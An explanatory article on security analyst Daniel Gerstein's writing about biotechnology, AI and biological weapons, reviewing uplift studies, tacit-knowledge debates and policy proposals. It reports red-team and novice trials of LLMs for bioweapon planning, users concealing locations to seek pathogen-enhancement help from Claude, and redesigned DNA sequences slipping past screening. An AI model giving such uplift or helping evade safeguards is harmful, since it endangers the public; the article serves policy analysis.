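# Daniel Gerstein on AI, biotechnology and biological weapons

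## Who Daniel Gerstein is and what the dispute is about

Daniel M. Gerstein is an American security analyst and former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security who has written about biotechnology as a security problem since the late 2000s. In 2024 he co-wrote two reports for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, one on AI and critical infrastructure and the other on pandemics from engineered viruses. The reports are part of a wider dispute over whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build or more destructive, and what governments should do about it. Much of the dispute is about how far even a good explanation of biology would help someone who means harm.

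According to the curriculum vitae that the U.S. House of Representatives (2017) published for a hearing that November, Daniel Gerstein earned an engineering degree at West Point, commanded army signals units in Germany, Bosnia and the United States, and after leaving the army ran a homeland security business at the defence contractor L-3 Communications. He has a doctorate in biodefence from George Mason University, with a 2008 dissertation on the potential for a bioterror attack. From 2009 to 2011 he was the Pentagon's principal director for countering weapons of mass destruction, where his duties included managing its policy office's positions on the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. From August 2011 to December 2014 he was deputy under secretary for science and technology at Homeland Security, and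 for part of that time acting under secretary, with a budget of more than $1 billion and five in-house laboratories. His book on the treaty, *National Security and Arms Control in the Age of Biotechnology*, came out in 2013. He joined RAND in December 2014, and the radio host Steve Gruber (2024) described him as a senior policy researcher there that April. An undated page from the Federation of American Scientists, where he is board secretary, lists the same post and an adjunct professorship at American University.

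Gerstein has run research budgets and worked on arms-control positions, but his CV lists no post as a laboratory scientist. He speaks with most authority on what a government can organise and pay for. Other people know more about how hard a particular piece of bench work is and whether a chatbot makes it easier, and they disagree.

### Two kinds of AI tool

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language; ChatGPT runs on one. A biological design tool is an AI system trained on biological data that predicts or proposes proteins, genes or other biological parts. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the second term and argued that the two kinds of system pose different risks. Both are dual use, meaning they can serve beneficial and harmful ends. For example, an assistant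 that helps a student repeat a published experiment will also help someone who intends harm.

Sandbrink worries that LLMs could make biological weapons accessible to more people. Unlike a search engine, which returns pages, an LLM can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level, and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. Sandbrink expected LLMs to become laboratory assistants that give step-by-step guidance and help when an experiment fails, and later to plan research and direct laboratory robots with little human input. Sandbrink notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes. A small group that could automate the work would have fewer people to recruit and keep quiet.

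Biological design tools mostly help people who are already skilled. In 2023 they could create only proteins with fairly simple, single functions, but Sandbrink thought that better tools might let a capable group make a pathogen substantially worse than anything in nature. Terrorism using such a pathogen looked improbable, since very few people want it and the design work would still take skill, time and money. Sandbrink argues that states might also find biological weapons more attractive if design tools made them more predictable. The United States developed such weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, because they did not keep well and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. Design tools would also make controls based on lists of known agents less effective, because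 new designs would not be listed.

Sandbrink sets out four combinations, on the assumption that nobody has put safeguards in place:

| | Without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| **Without biological design tools** | Only a few actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach the capabilities that already exist |
| **With biological design tools** | The worst possible harm rises | The worst possible harm rises, and more people can reach it |

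Sandbrink acknowledges that the tools don't fit the grid neatly. Design tools could help beginners too, once their designs work without laboratory testing. An LLM could let people operate a design tool in plain language, and LLMs trained further on biological data might become the strongest design tools.

Analysts still separate general-purpose AI from specialised design tools. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) do so in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, a RAND paper. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) do so in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report with separate recommendations for general-purpose models and biological AI tools. The distinction has a practical basis. Sandbrink observed that in 2023 a small number of companies built the big general models, at great expense, while universities and firms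 often released their design tools openly. A government can negotiate with a few companies, but it can do much less about a tool that anyone may already have downloaded.

### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much AI adds to what a person could already do with the internet and other existing resources. A home cook who gets a recipe from a chatbot gets almost no uplift if the same recipe is the top result of a web search. The uplift is larger if the chatbot identifies from a photograph why the cook's cake collapsed, because the cook would otherwise have needed a friend who bakes.

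Sandbrink cites a one-hour exercise in which students with no scientific training used LLMs to gather information about potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no second group working for the same hour with only the internet, so it cannot show how much of the result came from the LLMs. Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for controlled studies. Researchers have since tried to provide these in tests of uplift.

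Tacit knowledge is practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions supposedly fail to convey. Sandbrink's example is the muscle memory for using a pipette, a hand-held tool for measuring small amounts of liquid. An LLM does little to help with that. Other tacit knowledge is simply unwritten, like the small adjustments to a procedure that a laboratory has never published but could explain if asked. Some emerges only when several specialisms are combined. Sandbrink thought that an assistant with tailored advice and a grasp of many disciplines could supply some of this knowledge, and that robots might eventually take over the pipetting.

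Much of the argument about AI is about how much tacit knowledge matters. If most people are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, then even an LLM that explains everything perfectly leaves them stuck, and uplift stays small. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that tacit knowledge matters so much. Sandbrink also describes how AI could be dangerous without providing real uplift. If it makes the work look achievable, more people may try it, and more attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

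### Gerstein on biotechnology before generative AI

Gerstein's case began with the spread of knowledge. In his 2009 book *Bioterror in the 21st Century*, according to the bookseller Blue Cypress Books, he warns that as knowledge of biotechnology spreads, the chances of scientific breakthroughs and the potential for misuse both grow. This warning matches the access half of Sandbrink's distinction, with biotechnology itself in the role that Sandbrink later gave to LLMs. Gerstein analyses the prospect of an attack with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and aims more to develop a way of assessing threats than to predict behaviour. In April 2012, while at Homeland Security, he raised the same concern with a Senate committee in testimony titled "Biological Security: The Risk of Dual Use Research".

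He discussed the Biological Weapons Convention more often than any of the other rules meant to contain that spread. In December 2011 he spoke in Geneva at its Seventh Review Conference, one of the periodic meetings where member states review the treaty. Four years later, in *U.S. News & World Report*, he called on the United States to show "leadership and initiative" at the eighth. Others also thought the treaty lacked direction. In the week before officials gathered, Tarini (2016) wrote in *Keeping the Biological Weapons Convention relevant* that they could continue with a broken process or take concrete steps to revive it.

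On 25 April 2016, Gerstein published "How genetic editing became a national security threat" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article is about CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that lets researchers change an organism's genome precisely, quickly and cheaply. According to the magazine's summary, such techniques have made it possible to alter plants, animals and even humans rapidly and irreversibly, and the threats range from accidental releases to biological attacks. Three months later, he followed it with "Can the bioweapons convention survive Crispr?" in the same magazine.

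The Convention bans biological weapons based on their purpose, whatever technique produced them, so a weapon made with CRISPR is as illegal as any other. But the treaty has no inspectorate, and much the same editing work can serve a plant breeder or a weapons maker. As the technique gets cheaper and legitimate use spreads, it becomes harder to tell who is violating the ban.

Gerstein saw the value of biotechnology but wanted Washington to do more about its risks. His January 2016 column for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, opens with the technology's benefits in medicine, farming and manufacturing before turning to the "darker" side. In April 2015 he complained that the lessons of America's own past research into biological weapons seemed to have been forgotten. In February 2017 he wrote in the *Bulletin* that the country had "glaring gaps" and needed "a biodefense upgrade",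 and that June he warned in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, against cuts to bioterrorism funds. Together with his appeals over the treaty, these pieces amount to a steady complaint that biotechnology was spreading faster than the rules and defences around it.

Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel (2016) questioned this kind of alarm over gene editing in *Gene drives*, which also appeared in the *Bulletin*, six months after Gerstein's first CRISPR article. In the article, whose subtitle ends with the word "hype", they pointed out that since the early 2000s one advance after another had led people to predict that biological weapons would soon be easier, cheaper and faster to develop, and that CRISPR had raised similar concerns. Two years later George Mason University (2018), where Gerstein had earned his doctorate, published a study of genome editing and biosecurity. Its supporting papers included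 one by Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley on how to anticipate such threats, and another by Kevin Esvelt, subtitled "The Thing to Fear is Fear Itself", on gene drives, which push a genetic change through a wild population.

The sceptics' objection carried over into the debate about AI. Sandbrink relies heavily on Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, whose subtitle names expertise and organisation as the obstacles, for the history of failed weapons programmes. CRISPR gave a better tool to people who already had the expertise. A sceptic of 2016 cannot simply give the same answer about LLMs, because they offer some of the expertise themselves.

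## What Gerstein says about the threat and the government's role

Gerstein's two 2024 RAND reports come from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs under contract with the Department of Homeland Security, where he used to work. One is *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis: Synthetic Pandemics* (Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy, 2024). The other, which he wrote with Leidy, is about AI and critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as electricity and water.

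Gerstein seems to have treated AI and biology separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), in which the American information-standards body NISO summarizes the AI report, does not mention biology. *Synthetic pandemics*, Wain-Hobson's critical review of the other report, quotes many passages from it, none of which mentions AI. There is also no known op-ed by Gerstein on AI and biological weapons. It is therefore unknown how much uplift he thinks LLMs would give an attacker, or how he views convergence, the combination of AI with biotechnology so that advances in one speed up the other.

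The evidence for Gerstein's views since 2023 on biological threats comes mainly from the passages in that review. The reviewer, Simon Wain-Hobson, is a virologist who writes weekly essays against research that makes viruses more dangerous. He chose the passages to attack them, so they are probably not the report's best.

### How the reports judge a technology

The AI report looks ten years ahead. According to NISO, Gerstein and Leidy ask how five things will change in that time: the maturity of the science, the demand for it, the resources behind it, ease of access to the technology, and the policy, legal, ethical and regulatory impediments. They then work through scenarios, each made up of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences.

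For a water company, the threat might be a hacker who wants to shut off the supply. The vulnerability would be an old control system with a known flaw, and the consequence would be how many homes lose water and for how long. Catching the hacker, repairing the flaw and keeping a reserve supply would each lower the risk. A government that can't do much about one of the three can still work on the others.

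*Synthetic Pandemics* belongs to the same series and appears to follow the same plan. Wain-Hobson quotes a passage from it that repeats, almost word for word, the phrase about policy, legal, ethical and regulatory impediments. The verdicts in the quoted passages are given in words, and it is unknown what scores, if any, Gerstein and colleagues gave to threat, vulnerability and consequence.

### AI as a risk to infrastructure

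The operator of a power or water system may use AI to monitor and control equipment, in which case a fault or break-in can disrupt the service. An adversary may also use AI to plan or carry out an attack on the system. According to RAND's abstract, the report draws on writing about smart cities, where sensors and software help run services like traffic lights.

Gerstein and Leidy expect AI to be transformative and to spread through most of society. They also expect it to face many of the same issues as earlier information technologies, including cybersecurity, intellectual property and data protection. They think its progress depends on several other fields, including high-performance computing, semiconductors and robotics. A government could try to steer AI through any of these fields, although NISO lists them only as factors that will determine how fast AI matures. Gerstein discussed the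 report on Steve Gruber's radio show in April 2024.

Gerstein and Leidy distinguish artificial narrow intelligence, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. In common usage, a narrow system does a limited kind of task, a general one matches humans at most tasks, and a superintelligent one outdoes them. The report's boldest forecast is that AI will very likely still be narrow at the end of the ten years it covers, or about 2034.

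That forecast has held up poorly. The word "narrow" already fit LLMs badly in 2024, when a single model could translate a letter, write a program and explain a biology paper, and the models of 2026 do skilled work in many more fields. A department that expected only narrow AI until 2034 would prepare for many separate tools and be less ready for one assistant that can help with every stage of a project.

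Even so, the forecast that AI will stay narrow for a decade does not show that Gerstein thinks AI adds little to the biological threat. Biological design tools are narrow systems, and Sandbrink thought they could make the worst possible attack worse.

### Engineered viruses

In *Synthetic Pandemics*, Gerstein and colleagues ask whether someone could engineer a pathogen that keeps spreading from person to person and causes illness and death, and how the result would compare with a natural spillover, in which an animal virus infects a human. They focus on terrorist attacks.

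The first of their six key findings is that biotechnology will become more available, more capable, easier to use and cheaper. This is hardly new, since Gerstein had been arguing it since his 2009 book, and Wain-Hobson responds to it with "Gosh!" But the finding matters for the argument about AI because if biotechnology gets easier anyway, more people will be able to attempt an attack even if LLMs give them no uplift.

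Gerstein and colleagues are much less sure that an attacker would cause a pandemic. They write that the biggest limitation at present is incomplete understanding of how a pathogen's genes determine its behaviour. A virus also keeps evolving after release, so nobody could predict with much certainty how well it would spread or how ill it would make people. They conclude that a modified pathogen would not necessarily be more effective than a natural one, and that the risks of engineered and natural pandemics are similar. This view is calmer than the title of Gerstein's 2016 article on gene editing, in which he called it "a national security threat".

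It also differs from the sceptics of 2016 on the main obstacle. Ouagrham-Gormley stressed expertise and organisation, which some people already have, whereas Gerstein and colleagues describe a gap in what anyone knows. An LLM that only explains existing science would not fill that gap, but a biological design tool might narrow it, because it is built to make predictions. If so, their reassuring conclusion would weaken as the tools improved.

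Wain-Hobson thinks the gap never gave much protection. He points out that people did dangerous work on microbes before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and before anyone had sequenced a genome. He also argues that Gerstein and colleagues imagine an attacker who designs something new, when an attacker doesn't have to. If he is right, they underestimate the existing threat, and better design tools would add less to it than they suggest.

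He also objects to the comparison with nature. A spillover may be a single infection. By the end of 2024, people had caught two kinds of flu from birds about 2,500 times without a pandemic starting. Comparing one such infection with a pandemic of hundreds of millions of cases makes little sense. Natural pandemics also differ greatly from each other. The 2009 flu pandemic killed fewer than a million people, while the Spanish flu killed around 50 million. Saying that an engineered pandemic would carry a "similar" risk therefore gives a planner very little of the information they need.

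The choice of virus is another weakness. Gerstein and colleagues analyse a general category of respiratory viruses like the one that causes COVID-19, and according to Wain-Hobson they give the category the wrong class number. They set aside influenza, which has caused four natural pandemics in the past hundred years. Wain-Hobson compares this with the British government's mistake, before COVID-19, of planning for influenza rather than a coronavirus.

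He also complains that they leave out the 1977 Russian flu, which he thinks may well have come from a vaccine strain that its makers had not weakened enough. The omission is understandable in a report mostly about terrorism, but it leaves the report without a possible example of a pandemic that people caused by accident. Gerstein's 2016 article had covered accidental releases.

Wain-Hobson concludes that the report "has nothing to offer" and could lead Homeland Security to make poor choices. He accuses Gerstein and colleagues of learning the subject as they went along, and warns that senior officials who read only the summary will not notice the mistakes. His criticisms of the virology are serious, but they weaken the advice on preparedness much less, which he dismisses mainly as common knowledge.

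### Preparedness, rules and treaties

That advice is chiefly about speed. In a passage that Wain-Hobson quotes, Gerstein and colleagues argue that the outcome of an attack depends heavily on how long it takes to go from identifying a pathogen to having licensed vaccines, drugs and other treatments. If infections double every week and nothing else slows them, an outbreak will be about a thousand times smaller when a vaccine becomes available if the vaccine is ready ten weeks sooner.

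Faster vaccines limit the consequences of an outbreak, though they do not prevent an attack and come too late for the first people infected. They are useful whether the virus came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal, and whether or not AI helped anyone make it, so a government can invest in them without first settling the dispute about uplift.

The case for preparedness also holds despite most of Wain-Hobson's objections. If engineered and natural pandemics carry similar risks, the same defences will work against both, so the money is not wasted even if no terrorist ever attacks. If an engineered virus could be much worse than a natural one, the country needs the same defences on a larger scale. His point about influenza is a reason to develop vaccines and drugs quickly for many kinds of virus, since the next pandemic may not resemble the last.

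Gerstein was already working on preparedness before these reports. He and nine others wrote *Lessons Learned from the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Parachini, Bouey and colleagues, 2022), which includes chapters on governance in Wuhan and on reforming global pandemic preparedness. The title of another chapter, "You Warned Me, but You Did Not Convince Me", fairly describes how many pandemic warnings, including Gerstein's, had been received.

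Gerstein continued this theme in two appearances on Steve Gruber's radio show in 2023. The full title of the first, *Daniel M. Gerstein, Healthy nation, safe nation* (2023), includes a call to "build health security into national security". He returned in July for *America has immunized troops since George Washington's time* (2023), on how to improve military and civilian vaccination. Vaccination makes a population less vulnerable before an outbreak begins, but only to diseases that already have a vaccine. Against a new virus, a good vaccination programme would help mainly by getting doses to people quickly once a vaccine existed.

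Gerstein and colleagues doubt that laws, regulations or ethical norms would do much to hold back "a determined bioterrorist". Wain-Hobson likewise questions whether terrorists care about ethics. A terrorist will ignore the law too, but many laws do not depend on the terrorist's obedience. Laws could require sellers of made-to-order DNA to check what is being ordered and by whom, which is called synthesis screening, and could require AI companies to test their models. Both requirements would be meant to stop an attacker early, while he was still looking for materials or advice.

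Gerstein and colleagues may mean only that a terrorist will break the law, which nobody disputes. Or they may think that rules on suppliers would fail too, in which case there would be little point in regulating access to either DNA or AI. The first reading fits better because the sentence describes a determined person's attitude to obstacles, not what a seller might refuse to supply. There is no known proposal by Gerstein for rules on AI models that would settle the question.

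Wain-Hobson wants governments to act even earlier, at the research stage. If attackers can use scientists' past work, research that makes viruses more dangerous adds to the threat even when the scientists mean well. President Trump has since ordered a stop to such dangerous research at the federal level. Unlike faster vaccines, restrictions on research might reduce the number of people able to attempt an attack, although they cannot withdraw what is already public.

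Gerstein's known proposals on the Biological Weapons Convention are older, dating from around the 2016 review conference, when he called for American leadership. The convention binds governments, so it can discourage a state from starting a weapons programme or helping a group that wants one, and that help could matter a great deal to a group without money and laboratories. Terrorist groups are not parties to the convention, so it could restrain a group working alone only if member states enforced the ban at home.

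## How other analysts judge the risk and the remedies

Unlike buying vaccines, regulating AI models requires a government to know how much uplift the models give, because the rules cost money and slow research. Several groups have tried to measure that uplift since 2023.

### The 2024 red-team study and its critics

The best-known early attempt is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, which RAND published in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 15 teams of three people play attackers and write a plan. Twelve were the main teams, with three assigned to each of four scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two LLMs from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

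Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, which gives a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other a lower score than an ordinary average would. A plan with a 9 and a 1 gets 3 instead of 5.

Plans written with an LLM averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If LLMs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was rated satisfactory. One of the LLMs refused to answer so many questions that its users went back to Google.

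The other three teams were a side experiment. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last. The third team knew LLMs very well and scored highest of all 15, but fewer experts scored its plan, which also did not go through the group review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology mainly to careful reading of published research. The people on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM.

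Still, the main result compares eight plans with four, and the twelve scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. A test that small could easily miss a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) made this point in the *Bulletin* that March. He also thought a plan-writing exercise could not fully support RAND's public conclusion that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack, and complained that RAND had not named the two LLMs, so nobody could compare the result with tests of other models.

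OpenAI's experiment from the same period had similar problems. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them with biology doctorates, a single scenario and concluded that GPT-4 offered at most mild uplift. According to Walsh, participants who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps. Critics also objected to a statistical correction without which the uplift would have been statistically significant.

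Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed these two studies and two others and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular alarm. They found the research immature and often speculative. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies. Four of the review's thirteen authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell LLMs, but anyone can check the weaknesses the review lists. Weak evidence does not show that the risk is small, and Peppin and colleagues call for better tests as models improve.

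They mainly ask for analysis of the whole chain from intention to release, since information is only an early part of it. Suppose an attacker must get through five independent stages, with a one-in-five chance at each. The chance of passing all five is about 1 in 3,000. An LLM that made one stage certain would raise it to about 1 in 600. Any one person would still be very unlikely to succeed, but the chance would be five times higher, and how worrying that is depends on how many people try.

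### Novices with newer models

The 2024 planning result from Mouton and colleagues probably no longer holds. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans with a leading AI model. Mouton and colleagues had warned that this could happen, and said they had not measured how far the 2023 models fell short.

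The uplift is now large on computer-based biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, some with LLMs and some with only the internet. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts without LLMs on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better than they were. The novices did not get the most out of the LLMs, which often did better alone. Nearly nine in ten participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

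A test of practical work gave a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with very little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading LLMs of the time, with some safety filters turned off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

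Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs might have slightly hindered people, or they might have more than doubled the success rate.

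There were signs that the LLMs helped participants make progress, though not finish the work. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. If the trial had lasted longer than eight weeks, the group might have turned some of that lead into finished work. Yet both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single LLM. During the trial, the LLM users lost some confidence in the models, while the participants without LLMs became more confident that one would have helped.

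Because the laboratory was already equipped and stocked, the trial doesn't show whether a novice could set one up. It also used models that are now more than a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the LLMs had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, which will help people who failed because the instructions were wrong but won't do much for those who lacked the manual skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues graded only the advice, and accurate advice may not be enough to finish the work.

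AI companies have also become more cautious about their own products. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an early step in making drugs. The company keeps such abilities out of general access in its most capable model, and warned that without strong safeguards they could help people develop biological weapons. The restriction is better evidence of real concern than the warning, because withholding a feature loses the company customers, whereas a warning can make its product sound powerful.

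### Whether information or skill is the obstacle

Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments have assumed, without good reason, that the need for tacit knowledge is a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. From that case, and from past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, they list what makes a technical project succeed and argue that an LLM can put it into words. They then questioned three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o, about recovering a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. If they are right, models that are now two years old could already help a motivated person, and tests that assume the need for hands-on skill will prevent misuse understate the risk.

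But building a bomb is a chemical problem, and one man's success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey also didn't have a novice follow the instructions, and their finding seems hard to reconcile with the wrong advice that newer models gave novices in 2025. The users' expertise may explain part of the difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while beginners often can't do either. An expert's conversation with an LLM may therefore show what information the model can provide, but not how much a beginner would get out of it.

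The laboratory trial does support Brent and McKelvey on one important point. Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet 55% of the novices with only the internet managed it, as did 69% of those with LLMs. More people failed at a task that depended on choosing the right materials, where the LLMs often chose wrongly. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and that governments shouldn't count on inexperience to protect them. That seems right as a rule for planning, but it doesn't mean that most beginners would succeed, since about 94% of the novices in the 2025 trial failed.

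The case on the other side is strongest for engineered viruses. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that AI tools could already design simple molecules, including toxins, but had limited ability to make an existing pathogen worse and could not design a new virus from scratch. The committee attributed these limits to a shortage of data. Scientists had deposited more than 15 million genetic sequences of the COVID-19 virus, but had measured how the virus behaved for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on sequences alone can learn little about what makes a virus spread. Someone also has to build and test any design, which the committee called a bottleneck that better AI models do not affect.

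The National Academies committee thought that nobody can reliably predict how a virus will evolve, and it compared the problem to forecasting the weather from a butterfly's wings. Gerstein and his co-authors had made much the same argument about engineered viruses the year before, so his assessment was close to the scientific mainstream, at least until 2025.

The committee had listed the design of fully replicating infectious agents among the developments to watch for. Scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses, as Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, agrees that laboratories have grown viruses designed by AI, but says the tools still cannot invent one from scratch. Spreading through a city also requires much more of a virus than growing in a dish.

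Kaelber, who studies both AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses jump between species, thinks the bigger change is in how often designs work. For proteins meant to bind a target, about one design in a thousand succeeded in 2022, and by 2025 about half did. A team testing 100 designs would most likely have had no successes in 2022, and would now expect about 50. This eases the bottleneck the National Academies described, because each design takes as much work to build and test as before, but a team needs to test far fewer. Kaelber expects the size and budget of the team needed to keep falling. He criticises both biologists who dismiss the threat and people who expect AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation.

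### Lone attackers and states

The historical record gives little support to the idea of a lone attacker causing a catastrophe. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks of all kinds over about 50 years, or roughly one in 5,800. The median death toll was zero. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people have the skills and access to materials needed for such work. Both sets of figures come from a time when expertise was scarce, so they can't show what happens if AI makes it common.

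Cases of suspicious use so far point towards trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which, according to Kaelber, users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users as scientists. The cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, since someone might hide a location just because Anthropic does not offer its service there. Still, trials with novices measure only part of the problem, because an expert who gets a little help may be more dangerous than a beginner who gets a lot.

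RAND's August 2026 report, led by Steph Guerra, covers both kinds of attacker. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the report profiles six attackers, from an individual with few resources to a state whose science is close to America's. A lone person with little training may give up if information and materials are out of reach. A state can make or buy what it needs, so other countries have to persuade it that an attack would not be worth it. Ideological groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt.

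States and small groups can also prompt each other to seek biological weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, based on a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they can't show how likely the scenario is.

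Gerstein has written about terrorists and about states, but no known text by him ranks the two.

### Restricting tools or strengthening defences

Guerra's team proposes nine defences that limit access to dangerous information, cut off materials, detect misuse early or deter attackers. The team considered only disasters at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19, and concentrated on preventing a release. It proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies share warning signs, because an odd question to a chatbot and an odd DNA order may each seem unimportant until someone connects them. This seems sensible, but the system would need privacy rules, since nearly all the people it flagged would be doing ordinary science.

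Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a broader set of measures in their Harvard report of the same month. They want binding federal rules for AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set levels of computing power and biological capability, with safety tests before release and incident reports afterwards. Companies that submit to independent audits and stringent testing would get tax credits and some protection from lawsuits. The report would also make synthesis screening compulsory and base it on what a sequence does instead of whether it matches a list of known threats. Researchers have found that some redesigned sequences got past the screening software, which they then patched.

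Much of the Harvard plan deals with how to respond once prevention has failed. It includes permanent monitoring of wastewater for pathogens, better ways to tell an engineered virus from a natural one, and a reserve of private manufacturing capacity that the government could call on in an emergency. It would also set up an authority to speed up clinical trials and pay for prototype vaccines against the most worrying virus families. These last measures would bring the faster treatments that Gerstein and his co-authors want.

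Both reports treat this readiness as a deterrent as well. If a country can contain an outbreak quickly, an enemy gains less by starting one. This deterrent works best against a state that wants some advantage from an attack and fears the consequences. It works less well against a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible, and badly against someone who doesn't keep up with health policy. Stopping those attackers depends more on the controls on materials. RAND's newer report expresses more hope for such controls than Gerstein and his co-authors did for laws in general.

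Analysts also disagree about which AI tools to restrict. Kaelber argues that slowing down the leading general models would do little against biological threats, because specialised tools matter most for design. He would build the strategy around the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions for AI. Of the analysts here, he comes closest to Gerstein's emphasis on preparedness. Peppin and colleagues also want attention to shift from general models to those built for biology. But the computer-based tests of 2026 show a large effect from general LLMs, so leaving them out looks harder to defend than it did in 2025. A limit based on computing power alone would cover the big LLMs but could miss a small design tool.

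Restrictions on design tools could slow the development of medicines and vaccines, including a vaccine for the next pandemic, because researchers use the same tools and data for that work. This risk is easy to underrate. Guerra told Owens that legitimate scientists should get graded access to the most dangerous data, while most biological data stays open. A lot of industry data is already private, so controls would mostly burden universities and research institutes.

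Guerra also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and wants to build the defences before they are. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments should decide in advance which signs will trigger action. Deciding in advance could help people who disagree about today's risk. For example, a sceptic and a worried analyst might both accept that stricter rules should apply once novices with an LLM complete a laboratory trial at several times the rate of those without one.

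There is little time to build some of these defences. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine would take more than four years to build, whereas the laboratory advice LLMs give went from often wrong to noticeably more accurate in about a year. Several of the defences are also weaker if the United States acts alone, because a buyer turned away by an American DNA seller can try one abroad. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want common international standards for screening and a dialogue with China on reducing the risk.
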